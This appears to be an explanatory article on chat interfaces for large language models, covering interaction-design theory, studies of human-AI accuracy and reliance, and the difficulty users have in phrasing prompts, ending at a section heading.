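# User interfaces for large language models: usability, trust and safe use

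## What an interface to a language model does, and how chat became the usual one

A user interface for a large language model is the software through which a person sends requests to the model and receives its output. Most people use a chat interface, with a box to type or speak into and the conversation displayed above it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, though each now has other features too. The same model can be used through very different interfaces, and the choice of interface affects what people ask for, which mistakes they notice and how much of the answer they believe.

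### The model and the software around it

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its developers adjust it until it predicts the next words well across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to produce useful replies. The input text, called the prompt, can be a question, an instruction, or a pasted contract with "explain clause 4" underneath.

A bare model receives one block of text, produces a continuation and retains nothing. The chat software makes a conversation out of this. Each message by the user and each reply by the model is one turn. The software stores the turns, displays them as a transcript, and sends the earlier ones to the model again with every new message. It also sends other text, such as standing instructions that the chat window normally does not display. *When Words Cannot Describe*, an essay by Piras for interface designers, lays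 out the code behind a simple chatbot as a list of messages labelled "system", "user" and "assistant". The system message holds the standing instructions. All the text sent to the model has to fit into the context window, which is the text that the model can take into account when it writes a reply. The window is finite, so the early turns of a long conversation can fall outside it, even though the user can still scroll up and read them.

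The designers of chat software make several choices that users rarely think about. They decide what text the model receives besides the user's own, whether the answer appears as paragraphs or as a chart, and whether anything on the screen helps the reader tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one.

An agent is a model that carries out actions over many steps, such as editing files or sending messages. It works in a loop in which the model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model uses that result to write the next command. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are agents with their own cloud computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, and the dot then keeps working between conversations. An interface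 to an agent usually also has to show permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it.

### Seven stages and two gulfs

The standard vocabulary for what makes an interface hard to use is forty years old. In *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) observed that people think about a task in one set of terms and machines work in another. In one of his examples, a person running a bath cares about the temperature and rate of flow, but the two taps control hot and cold water, so making the water hotter at the same flow means turning both. A single-lever tap fixes this by using one direction of movement for flow and the other for temperature. But Norman noted that its mechanism is less visible and harder for a first-time user to work out.

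The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user intends and the actions the interface accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and the user's understanding of whether the result meets the goal. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) argued in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* that the more thinking it takes to bridge these gulfs, the less direct the interface feels. Norman's own refrigerator illustrates both gulfs. Its two dials affected each other in ways the labels did not reveal, and the temperature took 24 hours to settle, by which time he had forgotten what he had changed.

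Norman divided a user's interaction with a system into seven stages (four in his earlier versions). The user establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it, then perceives the state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. He offered this as an approximation. People skip, repeat and reorder stages, and he did not believe that cleanly separate stages really exist.

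His example was a letter on a 1980s word processor. The writer prints a draft and thinks it doesn't look right. To improve its appearance, the writer decides to use block paragraphs, which means replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file. The writer must then format the file and print it again to see whether the change worked. Word processors have since removed most of these steps by showing the page as it will print.

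Take a present-day case. A tenant has written to her landlord, and the letter runs three lines onto a second page.

| Stage | In a word processor | In a chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the goal | The letter should fit on one page | The same |
| Form the intention | Narrow the margins | Have the model shorten it, perhaps without having settled what can go |
| Specify the actions | Find the margin setting in the layout menu | Find the words: "Make this fit on one page" |
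| Execute | Click and drag | Paste in the letter, type the sentence, press Enter |
| Perceive | The three lines jump back to page one | A complete new letter appears in the conversation |
| Interpret | Same words, longer lines | Work out which sentences the model cut or reworded |
| Evaluate | It fits, and looks a little cramped | Does it still make every point? Does it fit? The conversation has no pages |

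Someone who wants a letter to fit on the page can ask for that in a chat window, without searching the menus or even knowing that margins are adjustable. Chat resembles a single-lever tap in that she can get the result she cares about without dealing with the mechanism. But she then has to check the result. If she had narrowed the margins herself, she would know that no words were missing. The model may have dropped a sentence, such as the one about the deposit, and she can find that out only by comparing the two letters. She also has to paste the new version back into the word processor to see whether it fits.

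The second stage also needs more attention than it used to get. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pondoc and colleagues (2023) argue that most research on interfaces took the user's intention as given, and could do so because designers had matched the available buttons and menus to what people were likely to want. An empty text box doesn't offer that support. A tenant who types "Make this fit on one page" is passing on her goal before she has decided what matters in her letter.

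Norman thought that people bridge the gulfs with a mental model, a rough idea of how the machine works that they form from what it shows them. Spreadsheets make this easy for accountants because they match how accountants already think. He judged the designer's task "complex, perhaps undoable" for a general-purpose system with an almost unlimited range of uses. A language model is about as general-purpose as software gets, and Subramonyam and colleagues add that even experts cannot predict its output from its input. Users fall back on a mental model they already have and treat the program as if it were a person who understands what they mean.

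### From ELIZA to the text box

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, between 1964 and 1966. Using it was much like using ChatGPT, in that the user typed a statement in ordinary language, pressed Enter and received a response (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*). But ELIZA worked far more simply. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes how certain key words in a sentence triggered rules for taking it apart. The program then assembled a reply, often from the user's own words. It ran on an IBM 7094 under the first time-sharing system, which let several people use one computer at once. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got the original code running again on an emulated copy of that machine.

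Weizenbaum made ELIZA's best-known script a psychotherapist because a psychiatrist can say "tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco" without seeming ignorant, so a program in that role needs no knowledge. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum never set out to build a chatbot, but wanted a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, a conversation with a machine. This reading is fairly well supported. It fits the title of the 1966 paper, and Weizenbaum's first article, in 1962, was already about a simple game-playing program that gave a "wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

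People in those years typed commands in a fixed syntax for everyday computing. Hutchins and colleagues also class this as conversation, because the user describes an action and the system describes the result, while the files or figures themselves stay out of view. They wrote that most interfaces up to 1985 had been of this kind. Ivan Sutherland's drawing program Sketchpad had offered an alternative in 1963, but the necessary hardware took some twenty years to become cheap. The Xerox Star, the Apple Lisa and the Macintosh then put documents on a picture of an office desk, and users worked by direct manipulation, pointing at visible objects and dragging them. Graphical interfaces replaced the command line for most people within about a decade. Hutchins and colleagues doubted that pointing could do everything, since a repetitive job, or an instruction about a whole class of objects, is easier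 to put into words than to act out.

Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri (2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014) brought back conversational interfaces but supported only a limited set of functions. They could find the nearest coffee shop or set a timer, but any request outside that set failed, however well the user phrased it. Piras cites a CNET report from before ChatGPT that 72% of people considered chatbots a waste of time.

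OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "low-key research preview", a text box with a language model behind it. The highest guess among employees for the first week was 100,000 users, about a tenth of the real figure. Other companies copied the format, which had three advantages. Users can type any request, such as asking for a difficult text in words a five-year-old would follow, so designers don't have to foresee each function or find a place for it in a menu. The format is familiar to anyone who has sent a text message. It is also easy to build, because the model already produces text and the list of messages in the code corresponds almost line for line to what appears on the screen. The AI engineer Linus Lee, whom Piras quotes, calls a conversational interface the "easiest and most natural way" to wrap a model's abilities.

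ChatGPT's popularity is strong evidence about the model but rather weak evidence that chat is the best interface for the work people do with it. ELIZA had a conversational text interface in 1966, and the chatbots that CNET's respondents disliked had one too. The difference by 2022 was the program behind the interface. Piras reports that the designer Maggie Appleton calls chatbots "the lazy solution", and he warns that a company that saves money by building one can face usability problems later.

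Companies have been adding to the chat box ever since. In 2024 Anthropic's Artifacts and OpenAI's canvas added a work area beside the conversation, where a document or program stays in place while the user discusses it. In *The shift from text to more dynamic AI experiences*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo later wrote that people liked the first canvas for writing but that it pulled them out of the flow of conversation. She also acknowledged that OpenAI had not designed the chat interface for making pictures, which is how many people first used it. Agents that write code or operate a web browser spread in 2025 and 2026. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT answer with a working calculator or bill splitter in the conversation. People still use most of these features through chat. Since late October some subscribers have been able to text their dot, an agent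 with its own computer in the cloud.

### Trust, reliance and safe use

Trust is the user's expectation that the model will get a task right, while reliance is the act of using what the model produced. The two often go together, but an employee with a deadline may paste in a summary she has doubts about, and someone who thinks highly of a model may still check its arithmetic out of habit. Researchers therefore cannot determine how people will act from a questionnaire about trust.

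Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten unit conversions right but only five out of ten tax questions, and a user asks it ten of each. He would act on six wrong answers if he accepted everything, and throw away fourteen right ones if he rejected everything. If he accepts the conversions and looks up the tax answers, he makes ten checks and acts on only one wrong answer, provided his checking is sound. His trust is then calibrated, meaning that it varies with how reliable the model is on the task. An interface that presents both kinds of answer in the same confident prose gives him little help in deciding which to check.

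Safe use concerns the harm that well-meaning people suffer or cause through the way they use a model. Deliberate misuse, such as asking for help with a break-in, is a separate problem. The simplest case is acting on an error, such as taking the wrong dose of a medicine because the model's answer gave it. An agent can cause harm before the user has any answer to read, for example by deleting a folder or sending an email. That risk grows as people hand over more work. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's new model brought agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own and raised questions about how safely companies can deploy them.

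Harm from dependence is harder to see because it can build up even when every answer is correct. A student may lose the ability to draft an essay unaided, or a lonely person may come to prefer the chatbot to other people. Even a simple program can have this appeal. People wanted privacy to confide in ELIZA, which worked by spotting key words.

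## Why a model's test score does not tell what its users will achieve

Developers usually publish benchmark scores for a model working alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Software sends each question to the model in full and grades the reply, so nobody has to work out what to ask or decide whether to believe the answer. This score is AI-alone accuracy. Predicting what people will achieve with the model also requires user-alone accuracy, the share of the same questions that people get right unaided, and user-AI accuracy, the share they get right while using the model.

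The help people get from a model can be measured as their accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Comparing their accuracy when using the model with the model's accuracy alone shows whether their involvement gained or lost correct answers. People can benefit from a model and still do worse than the model would alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a diagnosis experiment in which physicians using a language model did slightly better than unaided physicians, but both groups did worse than the model alone.

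### The same questions with and without a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the accuracy of people alone, models alone and people using models on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks. The researchers recruited 650 people in the US, who each answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and participants were not told which. Half of them had to attempt each of the nine questions themselves before opening the chat ("answer-first"), while the others could go straight to it ("direct-to-AI"). Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. To measure the models alone, the researchers put every question to each model 50 times.

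The table shows accuracy for the people who could go straight to the chatbot and for the models when allowed to answer in free text.

| Subject | People alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
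| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

In maths and physics, people with GPT-4o scored far higher than people alone and clearly lower than GPT-4o alone. Llama's users did not score significantly lower than Llama alone in any subject. On moral scenarios they scored 23 points higher than Llama alone, though people without it did at least as well. Averaged over the five subjects, the two models scored 25 points apart when tested alone, but their users scored only 9 points apart, or 5 in the answer-first group. Chang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to two opposing effects. People's questions are less clear than a benchmark's, so a strong model gets fewer right, but people also catch some of the model's mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

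The format of a test also affects the score. Many benchmarks require the model to reply with a single letter. GPT-4o scored 49% on high school maths in this format, and 85% when it could write out its working. On average, single-letter scores differed from the accuracy of users working with an AI by 21 percentage points, while free-text scores differed by 10.

Even knowing how accurately people and the model each answer alone is not enough to predict how accurately they will answer together. When the researchers predicted each question's user-AI accuracy from user-alone and AI-alone accuracy, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.55 for answer-first and 0.63 for direct-to-AI, where 1 would be perfect. The predictions therefore accounted for about 30% and 40% of the variation between questions. AI-alone accuracy by itself gave correlations of only 0.45 or 0.46. The limited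 number of people answering each question inevitably causes some error, but it explains little of the shortfall. A simulation with the same number of answers per question, in which users matched the model's accuracy, gave correlations of 0.88 to 0.94.

The study prevented participants from copying and pasting the question. Chang and colleagues reasoned that people with a question of their own have no text to paste. This is reasonable for a worry about a rash but less so for homework or a contract, and someone who pastes the whole question should get a score close to the model's free-text score. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on such questions without a user, so the exact gaps are out of date.

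### Whether the person adds anything

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the ChatBench data again, using answers from 667 people. The released data also cover two pilot studies and people who did not finish, so they include more than the 650 recruited for the main study. They define synergy as the improvement that comes from the joint process and that neither side's own contribution can explain. Their statistical model gives each person two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with the chatbot (κ):

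log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − β

log-odds of a right answer with the chatbot = κ − (β + γ)

Here β is the difficulty of the question for someone working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty with the chatbot. By this estimate, people gained 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o. Ability alone and ability with a chatbot correlated at only 0.34, so the best solo performers were often not the best with a chatbot. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, likewise found that skill at answering did not predict skill at using the AI.

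People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone. They gained 0.80 in log-odds on those questions and 1.40 on questions it could solve. Someone with an even chance of being right unaided would rise to about 69% and 80%, respectively. Users were probably not just copying answers, since the model had no right answer to copy on the questions it could not solve.

This result is weaker than it looks, because Riedl and Weidmann count a question as unsolvable if the model got it right no more than half the time in the single-letter format. GPT-4o could answer many of these questions when it could write out its working, as it could in the chat. The same problem affects their finding that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They give the model's score as 71%, which is its single-letter score. Its free-text score, weighted by the number of questions in each subject,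 is about 87%, well above the 78% for people who could go straight to the chatbot. People with Llama did outperform the model's free-text score, at 69% against 64% for Llama alone and 61% for people alone.

Another analysis in the paper avoids the problem by using the free-text scores. On questions that the person and the model would each probably have got wrong, the pair was 4.6 points more accurate than whichever of the two was better on that question (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). The effect is small, but it is the best evidence that people and chatbots can together reach answers that neither reaches alone. The conversations suggest how this could happen. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a user answered correctly but a model alone got right less than a tenth of the time. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the user the right answer, sometimes after first giving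 a wrong one or none.

Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with an older experiment in which a fixed AI displayed its answer, its confidence and an explanation, and people could not reply. People's accuracy rose by 6 to 25 points where the AI was right and fell by 11 to 14 where it was wrong. On all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who didn't. Being able to reply may well protect users, but the comparison can't establish that because the AI, the tasks and the participants all differed between the experiments.

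### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

User-AI accuracy combines two opposite mistakes, and researchers can separate them by counting right and wrong outputs apart:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

*From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 paper on legal AI, measures the same thing using the share of correct output that people accept and the share of incorrect output that they catch.

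In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two groups of people use it through different interfaces. Anyone who rejects a correct answer ends up with a wrong one.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 72 | 66 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong answers rejected and corrected | 4 | 10 |
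| Wrong answers rejected but not corrected | 2 | 4 |
| Final accuracy | 72 + 4 = 76% | 66 + 10 = 76% |
| Over-reliance | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |
| Under-reliance | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 14 ÷ 80 = 17.5% |

A study that reported only accuracy would show a tie, but the tie holds only when the model is right 80% of the time. If users kept the same habits with a model that was right on 95 questions, A would give about 87% and B about 81%. On harder material, where the model was right on only 50, A would give 55% and B about 66%. The harm each mistake can do also matters. For drug doses, B is the safer choice even at equal accuracy, because its users act on 6 of the model's errors instead of 14.

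Published rates are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports over-reliance of 1.7%, which is the share of occasions on which a team had the right answer and abandoned it because of the AI. Its under-reliance figure, 3.9%, is the share of opportunities for help that teams missed. Neither figure is comparable with the 70% above.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two main approaches to measuring reliance, each used in ten of them. The first counts every output, as the formulas here do, so a person who independently made the same mistake as the AI counts as over-relying on it. The second has people answer before they see the AI's advice, then counts how often they switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the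 AI was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly counts only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Asking for an answer first measures judgement more clearly, but it requires people to think before seeing the advice, which many would not do at home. ChatBench included a direct-to-AI group for that reason.

All these rates assume that an output is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's text can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. The tenant, for example, accepted a shortened letter that was mostly fine but had lost the sentence about the deposit. A researcher would have to score the letter point by point to count her mistake.

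### Ratings, time and workload

Many studies of interfaces measure something easier than reliance.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference rating | Which version people like better | Whether they got more right answers with it |
| Self-reported trust | What people expect of the model | Which outputs they accept, and whether those are right |
| Task time | How long people take to finish | Whether they saved time by not checking |
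| Workload scale | How demanding the task felt | Whether the effort caught any errors |

Interface A would probably do better than B on all four measures. Its users accept 86 of the 100 answers, so they have less to redo, finish sooner and feel less strain, and they may well like and trust it more. A company that relied on these measures would choose A, even though its users act on more than twice as many of the model's errors as B's users do.

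The measures are still useful for what they record. A checking step that doubles the time a task takes may go unused at work, and people abandon tools they dislike. When comparing generated interfaces with plain text, it also makes sense to ask which one people prefer. But Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on the AI appropriately, and trust can change while behaviour stays the same. They object similarly to two behavioural measures, the share of decisions that agree with the AI and the share that people change after seeing its advice, because both go up even when people follow bad advice.

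### When every participant sees a different answer

Unlike a button in an ordinary menu, a language model can respond differently each time it gets the same request, and participants in a laboratory test also word their requests differently. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) draw on four of their own studies, of in-car assistants and image tools. They argue that completion times and error rates rely on consistent behaviour from the system and a clear criterion of success, and that researchers can mistake a model's erratic output for a flaw in the interface. A participant who takes six minutes may have struggled with the layout or just received a long, muddled reply.

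Study participants can over-rely on a model only when it gives them a wrong answer, and chance determines which participants see one. If a model is right 80% of the time and each participant asks ten questions, about 11% of participants will never see a wrong answer. At 98% accuracy that rises to about 82%, so measuring over-reliance on a more accurate model requires far more participants or deliberately planted errors.

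Researchers often control the variation in a model's outputs by preparing them in advance. All participants then see the same mistakes, which makes any difference between two interfaces easier to interpret. However, participants can't ask questions in their own words or follow up, so the study leaves out most of what makes chat distinctive. Researchers who use a live model can record events such as fabricated facts and slow replies, as Park and colleagues recommend, and check afterwards whether a bad session was due to the model.

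### Where the right answers get lost

A low score for people using an AI model can come from the model, the user's lack of knowledge or the interface. Bean and colleagues show most clearly where performance is lost. They gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked which conditions might be relevant and what kind of care to seek. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they would normally use at home.

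Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, they did so in only 66% to 73% of cases, and participants listed a relevant condition afterwards less than 34.5% of the time. Very little of this drop came from gaps in the models' medical knowledge, and the largest part came after the model had already mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

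In ChatBench, more of the loss than in the medical study came from the model not giving the user the right answer. The researchers examined over 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong although GPT-4o alone got it right all 50 times. The model had given the right answer in 36% of them. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related question or left out a number. This difference makes sense because a maths reply often ends in one result that the user can match to an option, while a list of possible illnesses leaves the user to choose.

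Knowing the stage at which performance is lost does not establish why it is lost. Patients leave out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter, but an interface could make up for this by asking about them, as a doctor does. The medical study assigned people to its control group at random, so they knew about as much medicine as the chatbot users, yet their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Most of them used a search engine or went to a trusted website such as the NHS's. A lack of medical knowledge alone cannot explain how badly the chatbot users did. But the web pages also contained different information, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the interface.

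That would require giving similar people the same model through different interfaces, which neither study did. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) comes closer, because it tested several forms of assistance. On a hard subset of questions, people scored 38.3% with the best form of assistance, practically no different from the 37.7% for the AI alone. Software that chose between separate human and AI answers by confidence beat both. The people and the AI evidently had complementary strengths that the assistance did not combine.

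*Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) compared teams in which either a human or a language model instructed another model to reproduce a layout. The human-led teams matched the target less well, mainly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. The instructing models also used words, so words can evidently convey proportions, but people have trouble finding the right ones.

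Testing with simulated users would cost less than testing with real people, but simulated users are too competent. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and its scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Chang and colleagues had more success after training a simulator on real conversations from their study. For GPT-4o, the training raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on new questions from 0.41 to 0.63.

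## The empty text box: knowing what to ask and how to say it

Users of a language model can make mistakes before the model responds. In the experiments on maths and medicine, some participants left a number or a symptom out of their prompts even though they had the task in writing. People at home start with only an empty text box, and have to decide what they want, guess whether the model can do it and put the request into words.

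### From a goal to a request

Subramonyam and colleagues introduced the gulf of envisioning and divided it into a capability gap, a language gap and an intentionality gap. One of their examples is a person who wants an encyclopedia article about chocolate.

The capability gap is not knowing whether the model can do the task. A writer may not know, for example, whether it can look up this year's cocoa harvest or whether the books in its reference list will exist. If she underestimates the model, she does research by hand that it could have done, and if she overestimates it, she may cite a book that doesn't exist. The paper also uses the term for a different problem, working out the steps of a task. An editor who cuts two pages to one decides which points matter and which details can go, and a user who wants control over the result has to make those decisions and state them.

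Suppose she knows the model can write the article and asks for it to be "balanced". She may want the industry's view of cacao farming included, or she may only mean that the history of chocolate shouldn't take up half the page. This is the language gap. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that small changes in wording can produce very different text, so people work by trial and error.

The intentionality gap appears when a user types only "Write me a Wikipedia article about chocolate" and gets back an article with neat headings and fluent paragraphs. She has no plan to compare it with. If she had planned the article herself, she might have decided to include a section on the ethics of cacao farming, and would notice that it was missing. This goes beyond Norman's gulf of evaluation, because she can read the article easily but never decided what it should contain. Subramonyam and colleagues expect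 people in this position to over-rely on the model.

The obvious advice, to plan first and put the plan in the prompt, is hard to follow because people normally plan a little, write a little and change the plan when they see the result. Subramonyam and colleagues compare prompting to giving instructions for a peanut butter sandwich without making one. The writer can also edit a rough draft in a word processor to discover what she wants, or spread her request over several turns, though that approach has its own problems.

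Their paper is a theoretical analysis, but an experiment supports part of it. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 120 beginning programmers wrote and edited prompts for code. They struggled even with problems at their own level. Software automatically checked whether the resulting programs were correct, so the students didn't have to judge the output, and the intentionality gap can't explain their trouble finding the words.

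### What a blank box does not show

Discoverability is how easily people can find out from an interface what the system can do. Someone who opens a word processor's menu to count words may come across a command for building a table of contents. A chat box lists no commands, so users have to think of a function before they can ask for it.

Users tend to fall back on what they know. A writer used to search engines might type "history of chocolate", get a decent summary, and not learn that the model could have criticised her draft. *Trapped by Expectations*, a 2025 study of chat search, examined functional fixedness, the tendency to see a tool only in terms of its familiar uses. People with more experience of search engines kept writing separate, self-contained queries. Frequent users of voice assistants gave commands for tasks, while frequent ChatGPT users phrased their prompts directly and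 without much warmth. These are associations, and people who use voice assistants a lot may differ in other ways too.

### The thinking that a prompt requires

Someone writing an email to a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without putting it into words. If she asks a language model to write it, she may have to state who the reader is and what tone she wants. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* that this requires metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They compare the user to a manager who has to know the goal, divide it into tasks a team can carry out, judge the team's work and adjust the plan.

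The demands continue after the first answer. If the chocolate article is dull, the prompt may have been vague, the model may be poor at this kind of writing, or the result may have been unlucky, since the same prompt can produce a different text next time. Depending on the cause, the writer should reword the request, break it into smaller ones, do the work herself or try again, but she has only one article from which to judge the cause. Tankelevitch and colleagues say that she needs well-adjusted confidence in her own prompting to tell these cases apart, and enough flexibility to change her approach.

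The evidence cited for this argument comes from other researchers' studies. In one, writers found it much harder to instruct a model than to give it text to continue, because instructing pulled their attention away from their writing. But they had less control when they gave it text to continue.

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), people without AI expertise tried to improve a chatbot by writing prompts for it. They had trouble getting started and drew general conclusions from very little experience. They also preferred prompts that would be socially appropriate with a person to prompts that worked, even after the interviewer had demonstrated better ones. Tankelevitch and colleagues attribute this partly to inflexibility and partly to the lack of feedback about which prompts were effective. The lack of feedback seems at least as important, since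 few people could learn a skill well without seeing which of their attempts helped.

Later support for the theory is weak. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) found that people who knew more about AI used GPT's answers differently from people who knew less, but extracted information from it about equally well. Only one of the study's 20 measures showed a significant difference between groups, though, and 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold produce about one such result by chance. The study is therefore weak evidence for teaching people to evaluate answers as well as to write prompts.

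Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, recorded what people did when an early version of ChatGPT gave them unsatisfactory answers. They collected 307 conversations from 107 users, with 511 instances of dissatisfaction. The most common problem was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what the user wanted, although users rated inaccurate information as more serious. Many users did nothing about the problem. Others repeated the prompt, clarified what they meant, pointed out the error or changed the task, but 72% of the problems remained unresolved even then. Users who knew little about language models put in the least effort.

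The 72% is a share of answers that people already disliked, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT failed overall. The latest version at the time also had a training cutoff of September 2021, and rewording a prompt could not supply facts the model lacked. The figure is best read as a measure of how hard it was to fix a bad answer in ChatGPT's first year or so.

### The articulation barrier

In *The Articulation Barrier* (2023), usability specialist Jakob Nielsen argued that chat interfaces require people to describe their needs in prose, and that half the population of rich countries cannot write well enough to use ChatGPT well. He estimated that fewer than 20% could make advanced use of it, and his best guess was 10%. He had found no large international studies of writing, so he relied on reading tests and reasoned that writing is generally harder. He treated Level 3 on the OECD's literacy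 scale as the lowest level at which people can really work with a text.

The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* provides newer data for that scale, covering people aged 16 to 65.

| Literacy level | Share of adults, OECD average | What people at this level can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9% | Understand single sentences and, mostly, short simple paragraphs |
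| 1 | 17.1% | Find information on a page when the question points to it clearly |
| 2 | 31.4% | Understand longer texts and make inferences from neighbouring passages |
| 3 | 30.9% | Put together the meaning of long or dense texts and compare sources |
| 4 | 10.6% | Work through long, abstract texts and weigh subtle claims |
| 5 | 1.1% | Probably combine and evaluate several dense texts |

57% of adults score below Nielsen's cut-off, so "half" is, if anything, too low. The average scores in the United States (258) and Germany (266) are below 276, where Level 3 begins. Literacy has not generally improved since the survey he used. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports a significant rise in two countries and a fall in 11.

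But Nielsen's cut-off at Level 3 is doubtful. The OECD describes only the bottom 26% as low-performing, and people at Level 2 can paraphrase and handle more than one requirement at a time. The OECD also finds that just 60% of adults with tertiary education reach Level 3, so if Nielsen were right, about four in ten of them could not use ChatGPT well either.

The larger problem is inferring from people's reading skill how well they will do with a chatbot. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording directly by having GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions in the style of different kinds of user and GPT-5.4-mini answer them. GPT-5.4-mini got 82.4% right in the low-literacy version and 82.9% in the version for educated people without medical training. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 1.9 points worse for the low-literacy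 wording to 1.0 better. The only significant gap was with an expert-style version, at 83.4%. The expert prompts were the original questions with added instructions to reason systematically, so they test knowledge of a prompting technique more than the ability to write.

All the versions contained the same clinical facts and answer options, which real patients would not supply. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, models named a relevant condition over 20 points less often when talking with participants than when given the full scenario. Wording caused a loss of 2 points at most. The two results are not strictly comparable because the models and tasks differ, but the gap suggests that clumsy phrasing matters much less than missing information.

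The evidence is less reassuring for writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real prompts by Chinese users into English at varying levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 prompts to 34 models whose weights anyone can download. The models largely did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but prompts with poor organisation, limited vocabulary or thin content led to answers with the same weaknesses. Another model rated the quality of the answers on a five-point scale. Each aspect of a prompt was scored from 1 to 4, and each one-point improvement raised the answer's rating by 0.04 to 0.14. Improving one aspect from worst to best would therefore add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points, and the effects of several weaknesses could add up.

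This disadvantages people who use a model because they find it hard to write in English. They may not notice the problem, since the answer has no spelling mistakes. The study simulated fluency and considered only the first reply, and the model's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings.

Together, these results don't support the claim that half the population cannot use a chatbot well. Nielsen was right that many adults read with difficulty and that people struggle to specify what they want, but he gave no evidence that reading scores predict who will struggle. Department heads are highly literate, yet Nielsen himself points out that they usually fail to specify new software properly when they order it from IT staff. People who find writing hard can also now speak to most chatbots.

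### Suggested prompts, forms and examples

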